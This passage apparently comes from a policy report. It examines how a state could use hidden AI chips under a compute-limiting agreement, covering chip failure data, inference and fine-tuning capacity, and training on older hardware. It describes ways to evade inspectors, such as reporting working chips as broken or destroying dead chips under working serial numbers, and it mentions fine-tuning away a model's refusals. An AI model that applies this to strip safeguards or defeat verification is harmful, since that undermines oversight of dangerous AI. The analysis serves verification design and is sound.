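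A state with a hidden stock faces a different choice. It paid for the chips long ago, it cannot safely replace them, and inspectors are watching its declared chips, so the realistic alternative to running the old chips in secret is to have no secret computing power at all. Electricity for the example stock of 100,000 H100s would cost just under $100 million a year. That is a small sum for a government that badly wants a forbidden model, even though keeping the same chips might be a bad decision for a cloud company.

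Chips also become commercially obsolete partly because customers expect fast answers and will leave for a cheaper provider. These pressures may not matter to a secret programme. A weapons laboratory can wait until the next morning for results, and it has no competitors undercutting it on price. A long delay would hurt it mainly in a race with a rival, where its computing power relative to the rival's matters.

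The strongest reason to doubt this is that power and space are scarce at a secret site too. Matching the example stock's 100,000 H100e in whole-number or 16-bit arithmetic would take about 317,000 A100s drawing roughly 250 megawatts, 100,000 H100s drawing 140, or 40,000 B200s drawing 95. All of these would be hard to conceal, but the A100s would need by far the largest buildings and power supply. A party that could get only 20 megawatts without attracting attention could run about 7,900 H100e of A100s, 14,300 of H100s or 21,000 of B200s. The B200s' advantage would be even larger in low-precision work.

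So a party planning to cheat would probably declare its A100s and hide some of its best chips. That makes the A100's decline less reassuring than it looks, since the hidden chips would start out up to date. A shortage of power also limits how many chips a party can run on the first day, but that limit doesn't tighten as the chips age. An H100 that needs 700 watts today will need about the same in ten years, so a site that can power the hidden chips at the start can power them for as long as they work.

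## What hardware failure records show, and what happens to scrapped chips

Nobody can say exactly how long the chips in a hidden site will work. Chip makers rarely disclose failure data, according to Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*. The companies that run large clusters mostly publish how often their jobs stop, which is different from how often chips fail permanently.

### What Meta's 9% counts

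The best-known figures come from Meta, which trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024. The chips in such a run are synchronized, so a single fault can stop all of them. Over 54 days, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. Those 220 interruptions over about 2,420 chip-years of operation come to about 9 a year for every 100 chips. This rate counts interruptions, including any that the chip survived, so it doesn't show that 9% of H100s die each year.

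Epoch AI used all 419 interruptions to estimate that an H100 fails about once in 50,000 hours, which would be 17% a year. Including them all made sense because Epoch AI was studying whether interruptions would limit the size of training runs. But more than a third of the interruptions did not involve a GPU, so the figure does not show how long chips last.

Even a real GPU fault may do no lasting harm. An error in one part of the memory, for example, can kill the program that was using it but leave the chip able to run another. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting training after faults, separates such failures from those in which the hardware needs a reset, a repair or a replacement. It cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where operators cleared 22.7% of failures by restarting on the same hardware, and a study of 256 GPUs in which the figure was 73%. Many of the remaining failures may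 have needed only a reset, so the number of dead chips can't be worked out from these percentages.

One bad machine can also stop a job repeatedly. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Corrupted calculations interrupted the job 37 times, and engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers.

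Meta's newer job also had a lower rate of interruptions, at 2.3 a day for every 1,000 servers. GPU memory caused 155 of the 678 interruptions and faulty GPU computation another 50. If each server held eight GPUs, these two causes together produced about 3 interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs, compared with 9 in the Llama 3 run. Adding all 122 faults in devices on the servers' internal connections, which included both GPUs and storage drives, would raise the rate to 5. Salpekar and colleagues credit part of the improvement to fixes for particular faults and part to aggressively removing malfunctioning GPUs. A GPU that engineers remove early can't cause later interruptions, so interruption counts can understate permanent losses as well as exaggerate them.

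*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a smaller cluster of 504 GPUs, which had 17 failures in 55 days. That is equivalent to 22 a year for every 100 GPUs, but the count again includes faults outside the GPU, so it doesn't show how often the GPUs themselves fail.

### How many chips operators replace

A count of replaced chips would be much more useful, and Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, provides a small one. In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) followed 448 A100s there for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days. The A100s produced 14,821 serious errors, and Delta's staff replaced four of the chips, all because they would no longer start up. The H100s produced 1,821 errors, and staff replaced two chips because of memory faults.

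That is 0.4% of the A100s and 0.8% of the H100s a year. There were so few replacements that, allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.9% for the A100s and from 0.1% to 3% for the H100s. Even 3% is only a third of the 9% estimated from Llama 3.

There were thousands of errors but only six replacements, largely because staff replace a faulty GPU only if a reboot doesn't fix it. They let other jobs on the server finish before rebooting it, then run a health check. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, an earlier version of the study by Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), describes this procedure and also covers Delta's testing period. In that version, a single GPU accounted for 99% of nearly 39,000 memory errors of one type.

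Delta's replacement figures leave out the testing period, when errors were about ten times as frequent and staff replaced some defective hardware. A party that hid chips straight from the factory would have to deal with these early errors and defects itself. Delta's GPUs also ran under mild conditions. Liquid cooling kept them at around 40°C, and they were busy only 41% to 51% of the time, whereas a large training run keeps its chips busy for weeks at a time.

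The H100s' memory errors give some reason to expect higher losses from newer chips. H100s on Delta had about three times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as A100s over the same length of time, probably because they had more than twice as much memory. Both models can replace a faulty row of memory with a spare, but the H100 has no more spare rows than the A100, at 512. This repair failed eight times on the H100s in under five months and never on the A100s in two and a half years. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) covers many more chips, 10,693 A100s on three supercomputers, but it also counts errors rather than dead chips.

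### The defect that appeared late on Titan

Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran on 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs from 2012 to 2019, and its records cover that whole period. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) uses them to analyse more than 100,000 years of combined GPU life.

The laboratory had projected that Titan would have one GPU failure a day, affecting 2% of the machine a year. For its first two and a half years, it had about one a week, or 0.3% a year, according to Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*. Failures began to rise in July 2015. At the peak, Titan was losing an average of 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU, a rate that would have disabled 23% of the machine in a year.

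The failures came from the wrong type of resistor on the circuit boards. Wang, Oral and colleagues explain in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* that silver sulphide formed on these resistors until it broke the circuit. The processor itself was sound, but the board was hard to repair, so staff replaced the whole module. They had done this 9,500 times by July 2017.

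Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, reanalysed failure data for the 19,319 GPUs that the laboratory had installed before 2016. Of these, 4,220 (22%) had a recorded failure, many at around three and a half years old. The 22% understates how bad the defect was, because staff removed thousands of suspect GPUs before they could fail.

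Titan's record makes Delta's low replacement rate less reassuring for anyone who plans to rely on old chips, because Delta's record of its A100s stops after about two and a half years of normal operation, roughly the age at which Titan's troubles began. Cui and colleagues found no clear trend in the A100s' error rate over that time, but Titan also showed little sign of trouble in its first two and a half years. A manufacturing defect can also affect most of a hidden stock at once if the chips all came from the same production line. However, a rival government couldn't count on such a defect and might never learn of one that occurred.

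### How much of the example stock would survive

The table shows how many of 100,000 hidden H100s would still work at four steady rates of permanent loss, with no replacements.

| Annual loss | Basis for the rate | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | A100s replaced on Delta | 99,000 | 98,000 | 96,000 |
| 2% | What Oak Ridge projected for Titan | 94,000 | 90,000 | 82,000 |
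| 5% | Upper estimate of GPU interruptions in Meta's newer job | 86,000 | 77,000 | 60,000 |
| 9% | GPU interruptions in the Llama 3 run, all treated as deaths | 75,000 | 62,000 | 39,000 |

For chips with good cooling and competent staff, annual losses of around 1% or 2% seem most likely in the first few years, while 9% is a reasonable figure for a badly run site. The 5% rate is close to tritium's decay rate. A stock that followed Titan's path, losing 0.3% a year for three years and then 20% a year for two, would end with about 63,000 chips, almost the same as at a steady 9%, but its owner would have had nearly the full stock for the first three years.

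These differences matter little if algorithmic progress continues at the rate assumed in the earlier examples. The absolute weight of the hidden stock would then grow about 220-fold over five years with losses of 2% a year, and about 150-fold with losses of 9% a year.

An unnamed architect at Google supposedly gave a much shorter lifespan, of one to three years, for heavily used GPUs in data centres. This is weak evidence because it comes without a number of chips, a period of observation or a definition of the end of a chip's life. An operator might well call a chip finished when it is merely due for replacement by a better one. If heavily used GPUs broke within three years, a large part of Delta's A100s should have failed by March 2025, even allowing for their lighter load, and CoreWeave's A100s would hardly have been fully booked in late 2025.

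The Llama 3 run can't refute the architect's claim, because it lasted only 54 days and the H100 was still fairly new. Chips that wear out in their third year would not have worn out by then. No H100 had been in service for five years by October 2026, so the five-year figures in the table are all extrapolations.

### Load, heat, spare parts and storage

A hidden stock could fail faster or more slowly than chips in an ordinary data centre. Heat seems to be especially important. Zimmer and colleagues name it as the main contributor to failure on Titan, where GPUs at the top of a rack, in the warmest air, failed sooner and more often than those below. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary of the survival study also reports a strong correlation between failures and use. If a secret site limited its cooling because large cooling units are visible from above, more of its chips would probably fail.

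Shutting a site down whenever a satellite passes over might not help, because repeated heating and cooling can loosen a chip's connection to the circuit board. Cui and colleagues list this as one of the usual reasons a server suddenly stops detecting one of its GPUs. When a loose connection is the cause, a technician may be able to restore the GPU just by refitting it.

Spare parts are a bigger problem for an owner hiding its chips. Nvidia had stopped making the K20X when Titan's GPUs began to fail in large numbers. Oak Ridge eventually got thousands of replacements, some from existing stocks and some newly made, but it was a national laboratory with Nvidia's full cooperation. Nvidia also built a model to predict which GPUs would fail next, and at the peak it was right more than 90% of the time. A government that denies having undeclared chips can't ask Nvidia for this kind of help.

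The owner can still take parts from its own broken machines. Suppose the example stock sits in 12,500 servers with eight H100s each and loses 5% of its chips a year at random. After five years, about 77,000 chips still work, but only 13% of the servers have all eight working. An owner that needs complete servers could use only about 13,000 chips without moving any between machines, but technicians who can move them could fill nearly 9,700 servers and use almost every surviving chip. Moving chips is skilled work but doesn't require a chip factory. Much of the equipment that breaks in a data centre is ordinary, such as storage drives, cables and network switches, and an agreement on AI chips would probably leave it on open sale.

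The least certain part of the estimate is how many more chips the owner would lose without the manufacturer's help. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping models running when hardware fails, cites IBM's experience that 2% to 5% of hardware fails each month and that many of the failures need repair by the vendor. These rates probably include many failures other than dead GPUs. But if every failure permanently removed a chip, a stock of 100,000 would fall to about 30,000 after five years at the lower rate and to fewer than 5,000 at the higher one. Both losses are far greater than any in the table, so a party that can't repair its chips might lose them much faster than records from well-supported clusters suggest.

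A party could also leave the chips switched off until it needs them. According to Wang and colleagues, the resistors on Titan's GPUs could fail even when the GPUs were idle, because an electric current through the part was enough. This suggests that an unpowered GPU might have lasted longer, but the record has none for comparison, since every card was in a working supercomputer. Corrosion doesn't always need a current, so a careful owner would want to keep the chips in clean, dry air. Storage would at least avoid the heat and heavy use that shortened GPU lifetimes on Titan.

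Stored chips do no computation, so storage suits a party that wants to be able to break the agreement quickly more than one that wants to train models in secret every year. Waiting may even be attractive if methods keep improving, because each chip can accomplish more when it is switched on. The owner also saves electricity and reduces the risk of discovery.

### Declared chips that only seem to break

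Failures reduce the number of hidden chips, but false reports of failure can increase it. Suppose an owner reports that a declared chip has broken, and inspectors remove it from the inventory. If the chip actually works, the owner can move it to a secret site. This creates a new error in the inventory even if the opening declaration was accurate, and the chip may be more modern than any the party could have hidden at the start.

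Uncertainty about real failure rates makes it easier to hide working chips by reporting them as dead. If the owners of China's 1.12 million H100e reported losses of 9% a year, they could write off about 100,000 H100e annually, as much as the entire example stock. If only 2% had really failed, about 78,000 of those would still work. An inspector who had read that 9% of H100s fail each year would not find the report suspicious. Any other country could do the same, and the United States has far more chips to do it with.

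An owner may honestly retire chips that are still usable. A GPU that fails once a month is a nuisance in a training run with 16,000 others, so Meta had good reason to isolate such GPUs. A secret programme that runs many small copies of a model could still use them, since a fault would stop only one copy. Titan's discarded modules each had a bad resistor but a working processor, so a workshop that could replace the resistor might have recovered thousands of GPUs that the laboratory had scrapped.

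The draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, counts a broken chip as a working one until its destruction has been certified. An owner then gains nothing by reporting a failure, because the chip remains in the inventory and inspectors can still ask to see it. Inspectors also don't have to judge whether the chip is beyond repair, which would be difficult and open to dispute. For the rule to work, the owner must destroy the processor itself, because crushing a circuit board would achieve little if someone had already removed the processor.

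An owner could still evade the rule by having a dead chip destroyed under a working chip's serial number. At a 2% failure rate, Chinese companies would accumulate more than 22,000 H100e of dead chips a year. Inspectors would therefore need to identify each processor by something other than a label and record that identifier while the chip still worked. The volume would also be large, since losses of 2% to 9% a year from the world's 20 million H100e would mean certifying the destruction of 400,000 to 1.8 million H100e annually.

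Owners may resist destroying chips that still work, for instance if an agreement requires them to give up some of their capacity. Baker suggested in 2023 that such chips could be stored until they are obsolete and then destroyed. That would make the loss easier to accept. A chip that loses a third of its market value each year is worth about 13% of its original price after five years.

Stored chips keep their computing power, though, so inspectors would have to guard them as closely in the fifth year as in the first. If 2% failed each year, a government that expelled the inspectors after five years and seized a store of 100,000 H100s would get about 90,000 working chips, and perhaps more, since the chips would have been switched off.

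## Using hidden chips to run and fine-tune an existing model

A party with hidden chips can copy a model that somebody else has trained instead of training one from scratch. It can run the copy in secret and adapt it with further training, which takes far less computing power than the original training. Aging makes chips less useful for every purpose, but it matters less for these two than for any other, and least for inference (running the model).

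### Why inference tolerates old chips

Inference is easy to split among many chips because each request can be processed independently. Ten thousand copies of a model can answer separate questions without exchanging any data, and each copy needs only enough chips to hold the model in memory. The owner can put the copies in different buildings or cities.

The chips that hold one copy of the model have to work together, and they often sit idle while data arrives from memory. Operators therefore process requests in batches, so that a single read of the parameters (the model's internal numbers) serves every request in the batch. A language model writes in tokens, which are fragments of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. Writing one token for one request takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. If each parameter is stored in 8 bits, or one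 byte, a batch of B requests requires roughly 2B operations for every byte of parameters read.

An H100 can do about 590 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it spends part of its time waiting for memory when a batch has fewer than about 295 requests. For the larger A100, working with 8-bit whole numbers, the threshold is about 156 requests. In small batches, the A100 runs at 60% of the H100's speed, the ratio of their memory bandwidths, even though its arithmetic is only a third as fast.

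Many recent models need far larger batches to keep a chip's arithmetic units busy. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 for anyone to download, is a "mixture of experts". Most of its layers contain 256 groups of parameters, called experts, and use only eight of them for any one token. Each expert processes, on average, one in 32 of the requests in a batch, so an operator would need more than 9,000 requests at once to keep H100s from waiting for memory. Long texts add to the demand on memory, because the chips must store and reread a record of each request's text so far. Verda, a cloud company, notes that with large batches and long texts these records can take up more memory than the model itself.

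### What the example stock could run

DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures on how it serves DeepSeek-V3 and R1, a version of V3 trained to reason at length before answering, though they are no longer the best open models. Each has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for any one token. At 8 bits per parameter, each model takes up 671 GB, slightly more than the 640 GB of memory in a server with eight H100s. Two servers can hold a copy with plenty of memory left to process requests, so 100,000 H100s can hold 6,250 copies. The 16 chips running one copy draw about 22 kilowatts, including cooling, which many ordinary commercial buildings can supply.

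Over 24 hours in early 2025, DeepSeek's service read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). Each answer appeared at 20 to 22 tokens a second. The service used an average of about 227 servers with eight H800s each. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same arithmetic speed but slower links. Dividing the output by the number of servers gives

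168 billion ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 227 servers ≈ 8,600 tokens a second per server.

The example stock would fill 12,500 such servers, 55 times as many as DeepSeek was using to serve all its customers. At the same rate per server, they would generate about 107 million tokens a second, enough to produce about 5 million answers at once.

Short tests give higher figures. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* lists 14,800 output tokens a second for each of DeepSeek's H800 servers. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), from LMSYS, a group that develops software for running models, reports 22,300 per server in a test on 12 servers of H100s. But both figures count only the servers that write answers, and these systems use other servers to read requests. DeepSeek's daily average covers both kinds of server under real demand, so it is a safer basis.

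Even the daily average assumes that many servers share the work over fast links. Two servers alone in an office would generate text more slowly because they have less spare memory for large batches. Their owner could recover some of the loss by accepting slower answers. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* notes that this lowers the cost of each token.

Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for A100s. The nearest guide is the H20, another Nvidia chip for China, which has only 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed but faster memory. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports 5,700 output tokens a second from each H20 server. That is 26% of the H100 result and 39% of DeepSeek's, although the H20 test used longer requests. With 85% less arithmetic speed, the H20 therefore produced roughly two-thirds less output. Its output would not have fallen if only memory bandwidth mattered,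 so arithmetic speed clearly still matters in the large batches that commercial services use.

A cautious guess is that the A100 would produce a third of the H100's output, in line with the A100's slower arithmetic. To reach that, the owner would have to convert the model to 8-bit whole numbers. An owner who kept the model at 16 bits would need three servers per copy and might get only a sixth of the H100's output.

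| | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 A100s, 8-bit | 100,000 A100s, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per copy | 16 | 16 | 24 |
| Copies | 6,250 | 6,250 | about 4,200 |
| Output (million tokens a second) | 107 | about 35 | about 17 |
| Answers in progress at 21 tokens a second (million) | 5.1 | about 1.7 | about 0.8 |

The A100 columns are for the 80 GB version. Even in the worst of these cases, a stock of chips that Nvidia introduced in 2020 could do about nine times the work of DeepSeek's whole service in early 2025.

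### How much more the same chip can do each year

An old chip can run newer and better models. In March 2023 GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology, and cost $37.50 per million tokens in Epoch AI's price records. In December 2024 Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12 per million tokens. Anyone can download Phi 4, and its 14 billion parameters take up about 28 GB, so it fits on a single A100. A party that hid 100,000 A100s in 2022 could therefore, by December 2024, have run 100,000 copies of a model that beat GPT-4 on this exam.

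Developers rarely disclose how much computation an answer takes, so the best evidence of the general trend comes from prices. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

The best-known example from that report is a much steeper fall in price. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Luna could do about as well for $0.0004, a fall that Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts at roughly 725-fold. This is about 80-fold a year, so it is poor evidence of the average rate.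 Luna is also proprietary, so a party with hidden chips could not simply download it.

The 13-fold average also covers very different rates. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, a Turkish news story on the report, says that costs fell by 66% a quarter at first but by only 32% a quarter two years later. The yearly decline therefore slowed from about 75-fold to less than fivefold. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* repeats Epoch AI's caveat that developers may also tune models to well-known tests without improving them as much at real work.

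*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT, 2025) found that the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. These figures are generally lower than Epoch AI's earlier estimates, which ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. Epoch AI measured the price per token, while Gundlach and colleagues measured the price of completing the whole test. The difference matters because newer models often write many more tokens before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues too found that the decline varied widely by level, from 1.7-fold a year for the lowest band of scores on GPQA Diamond to 31-fold for the highest.

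These falls in price can happen because new chips do the same work for less money, because sellers accept smaller profits, or because models and software need less computation. Only the part that comes from needing less computation helps someone who has already bought and hidden their chips.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate it by looking at open models, which leave little room for large profits because any company can host them. They found that prices fell about 4.6-fold a year. Dividing by 1.43 to account for the yearly improvement in chips left an improvement of about threefold a year, the same rate assumed in the earlier examples. The 90% interval on GPQA Diamond is wide, from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. The threefold rate also applies only to models that were the cheapest for their score or the best for their price when they appeared. Across all open models, the GPQA Diamond data are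 compatible with no improvement.

Posted prices have fallen much more slowly. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) at Oxford built an index from 21,024 prices and a scale of model quality. The quality-adjusted price of a token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%). All of the fall came from better models arriving at similar prices, and the adjusted price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) estimated that token prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones.

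The Oxford index doesn't refute the 13-fold figure. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but the results did not show whether it rose or fell. The number of tokens each model uses came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's record low prices. Zhu concludes that the data cannot be used to test Epoch AI's trend.

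The table divides each estimate by 1.43 to account for hardware. The last column still includes changes in profit, except in the row for open models.

| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Yearly fall in price | Fall without better hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Reaching a given score on five tests | 13-fold | about 9-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all models | Reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond or in mathematics | 5.3- and 11.7-fold | 3.7- and 8.2-fold |
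| Gundlach and colleagues, open models | The same | 4.6- and 4.7-fold | 3.2- and 3.3-fold |
| Du | A token from an economy or mid-range model | 1.9- and 1.6-fold | 1.3- and 1.1-fold |
| Zhu | A token at constant quality | 1.7-fold | 1.2-fold |

The figures for completed tests are more relevant to a hidden stock of chips, because its owner cares about finishing a job and can choose the most efficient model for it. The lower two rows may also understate the gain in efficiency, because chip rents rose in early 2026. A provider that kept its token prices flat as rents rose was probably getting more tokens out of each chip.

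If the gain were threefold each year and 2% of the chips were lost each year, the example stock could do about 25 times as much work of a fixed quality after three years. At Zhu's central estimate, the gain would be about 1.6-fold. At the bottom of Zhu's range, cheaper hardware could account for the entire fall in price, in which case the hidden chips would gain nothing.

Old chips may also benefit less from some advances in methods. Part of the recent saving comes from arithmetic on shorter numbers, which newer chips can speed up more than the A100 and H100 can. Other savings carry over completely, such as those from training a small model on a large model's answers. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this technique as one reason that strong models become cheap so quickly.

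### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning can adapt a general model to a secret purpose, for instance by training it on classified documents or removing its habit of refusing dangerous requests. Training takes about six operations for each token and each parameter in use. One billion tokens, the text of several thousand books, would therefore take DeepSeek-V3

6 × 37 billion × 1 billion ≈ 2.2×10^20 FLOP.

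At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s could do that in less than ten minutes and 1,000 A100s in about half an hour. Mixture-of-experts models often reach lower utilisation, but even at a quarter of this speed the A100s would finish in two hours.

Memory is more of a constraint. Full fine-tuning typically needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because it stores corrections and running averages alongside each one. For DeepSeek-V3 this comes to 10.7 terabytes, or at least 134 H100s, compared with the 16 needed to run a copy. Some other methods leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, which takes little more memory than inference.

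Reinforcement learning takes more computation. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training then makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Developers publish little about how much computation they use for this. Epoch AI calls the data on how reinforcement learning scales "thin" and thinks the method has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, OpenAI's first reasoning models.

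Suppose a developer fine-tunes DeepSeek-V3 on 10 million of the model's own attempts, each 10,000 tokens long. Generating these 100 billion tokens takes about 15,000 chip-hours at the rate DeepSeek's H800 servers achieve. Training on them takes 2.2×10^22 FLOP, or about 16,000 chip-hours at 40% utilisation. Generating an attempt requires a third as many operations as training on it, but takes about as long because the chips are often idle while data arrives from memory.

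In practice, inference often takes more than half of the time. If the model solves a problem on every attempt, or on none, developers usually discard those attempts because the model learns nothing from them. Discarding half of all attempts would cut the learning time to 8,000 chip-hours and raise inference's share to two-thirds. Old chips can handle this inference reasonably well for the same reasons that they can serve a model.

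The whole run would take days, even though the example stock has enough capacity to finish it in about 20 minutes, because the model has to learn from one round of attempts before it starts the next. At 20 tokens a second, writing an attempt takes more than eight minutes, so 500 rounds would take about three days however many chips the owner had. A run ten times as large, with the same number of rounds, would need about three hours of the stock's capacity and could also finish in three days.

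Leading developers probably use far more computation than this on reinforcement learning, but a party that wants to add one dangerous skill to an existing model doesn't have to match them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek trained the original model on 2,048 H800s. The example stock has almost 50 times as many chips.

### Where the model would come from

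All of this requires a capable model, and openly released models are the easiest source. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that open models trail the best proprietary ones by a few months to a year. According to Epoch AI, even models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. An agreement could stop further releases but could not recall the copies people already have.

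A party could also steal a proprietary model or keep one that it trained before the agreement. A model's parameters are stored in a file, and DeepSeek-V3's 671 GB fits on one ordinary storage drive. Inspectors would find such files far harder to count than chips.

Later models matter as much as the first one, because a hidden chip gains value at the rates in the table only if its owner keeps getting more efficient models. If an agreement ended open releases and developers guarded their models well, the owner would have to rely on fine-tuning the old model and running it with better software. The growth rate a in the formula for absolute weight might then fall close to zero, and even a slow loss of chips would shrink the stock's absolute weight. Published research would make it hard to cut off the supply of more efficient models, because the owner could still use new methods to train small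 models of its own.

### Jobs of fixed difficulty and contests

The declared side will run better models on far more chips. How much this helps depends on what the hidden chips are doing.

If a government wanted a model to read the private messages of 100 million people, and each person sent 5,000 tokens a day, the model would have to read 500 billion tokens a day. DeepSeek's service read 608 billion in a day on 227 servers, but 342 billion of those were cached, so it processed only 266 billion. At that rate, the government would need about 430 servers, or some 3,400 H100s, which is less than 4% of the example stock. The task wouldn't get harder when others got better chips, and next year's models would probably let the government do it with fewer servers. Helping an amateur to make a pathogen is similar, since the biology doesn't become more difficult when other people get better models.

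Some cyber operations also require only a fixed level of skill. A factory may run control software that nobody has updated for ten years, and a model that can break into it today will still be able to next year. Against a well-defended target, the same model will become less likely to succeed as defenders use stronger models to fix flaws first. But many owners of old equipment are slow to install fixes, and hidden chips would be most useful against them.

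In a real contest, hidden chips fall behind quickly. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model through a test has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models are larger and reason for longer. Chips have also become cheaper, so the computation needed must have risen even faster, at least fourfold a year if profit margins stayed the same. Hidden chips that can do three times as much work each year at the previous year's level could then do only a quarter as much at the newest level. This estimate rests on very few models, but it suggests that a secret programme would have trouble keeping up in AI research or a fast-moving military competition, even if it could steal every new model.

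In a contest, the number of AIs matters as well as their quality. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million AI workers, and noted that this could still look like "peanuts" beside a world workforce about a hundred times larger. The example stock can produce 5 million answers at once, but this would amount to fewer than 5 million workers if each worker's job needs several models or long periods of reasoning. By October 2026, Epoch AI was writing that the computing capacity under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

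Tabarrok thinks open models are less of a threat than they appear because proprietary models keep getting cheaper at every level of performance. That is a good argument about competition for customers and about other contests. But falling prices offer little protection when the difficulty of a task is fixed, because someone with hidden chips can complete it without having the cheapest model.

Hidden chips can also matter more in a contest between two states than their share of the world's capacity suggests. The chips smuggled into China are a small part of the world's capacity but probably about a third of China's, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If a government left a third of its capacity out of its declaration, its real capacity would be one and a half times the declared figure. A rival that had agreed to match that figure would start at a serious disadvantage, which would last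 as long as the agreement kept both sides' declared capacity fixed and the hidden chips kept working.

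## Pooling many older chips at one site to train a model

Training a model from scratch is harder on old chips than running or fine-tuning an existing one, because thousands of chips have to work on the same calculation and keep exchanging results. A party with enough old chips might still manage it. When Epoch AI compiled its list of training runs, the largest known one was for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at an estimated 5×10^26 FLOP. The example stock of 100,000 H100s does about 4×10^19 FLOP a second at 40% utilisation, so it would need

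(5×10^26) ÷ (4×10^19) ≈ 1.25×10^7 seconds,

or just under five months.

Epoch AI separately estimates that the Grok 4 run took 246 million H100-hours, which the example stock could supply in about 100 days. The two estimates agree only if xAI's chips reached 57% of their 16-bit peak, or did some of the work in 8-bit numbers. xAI's public statements are vague, so the difference between about 100 days and five months is well within the uncertainty.

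### How many A100s would do the same work

Matching the example stock would take 317,000 A100s, more than a third of all the A100s in Epoch AI's sales table, so very few parties could have hidden that many. A party with 100,000 A100s could still do a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 15 months.

The earlier power figures of 250 megawatts for these A100s and 140 for the H100s assume that a data centre uses twice the rated power of its chips. For Grok 4, Epoch AI instead multiplies each chip's maximum power by 2.03 to cover other computing equipment, and again by 1.2 to cover cooling and electrical losses. On these assumptions, the A100s would peak at about 310 megawatts and the H100s at about 170, although average use during training is typically about three-quarters of the peak.

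Electricity for a five-month run would cost around $70 million with the A100s and $40 million with the H100s, at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. The difference is small compared with the $490 million that Epoch AI estimates the whole Grok 4 run cost. A state that already owned the A100s would find it much harder to hide a 250-megawatt power draw than to pay for it.

### What the chips lose by working together

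Training runs vary widely in how much of their chips' peak speed they use. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of how to remove dangerous knowledge from training data, reports 56% utilisation on a cluster of only 128 H100s. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% for B300s in steady operation, or 18% including the slow period after each restart. The B300 is much newer than the H100 and has more than twice its peak speed, but these B300s each did about 470 trillion useful operations a second, compared with 558 trillion for each H100. At 18% utilisation, the example stock would need almost 11 months to match Grok 4.

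Much of the loss comes from communication. In each training step, groups of chips process different pieces of text, work out how the model's parameters should change, and average the proposed changes before the next step. When a model is too large for one chip, the chips within a group also exchange partial results many times per step. Mixture-of-experts models add traffic because each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts. Replacing 100,000 H100s with 317,000 A100s keeps total computing power the same but more than triples the number of chips that have to stay synchronized.

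*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei's engineers trained a model with 718 billion parameters on the company's own Ascend chips, and how much they gained by improving the software. They began with 4,000 chips at 18.9% utilisation. They then had chips compute while data was in transit, reduced what each chip had to store, and redistributed the model's experts (its specialised sub-networks) so that no chip had far more work than the others. With these changes, 6,000 chips reached 30% utilisation. Total output rose 2.4-fold, and the better software contributed slightly more than the extra chips. A secret project would need engineers who could do the same, but Huawei has published its methods.

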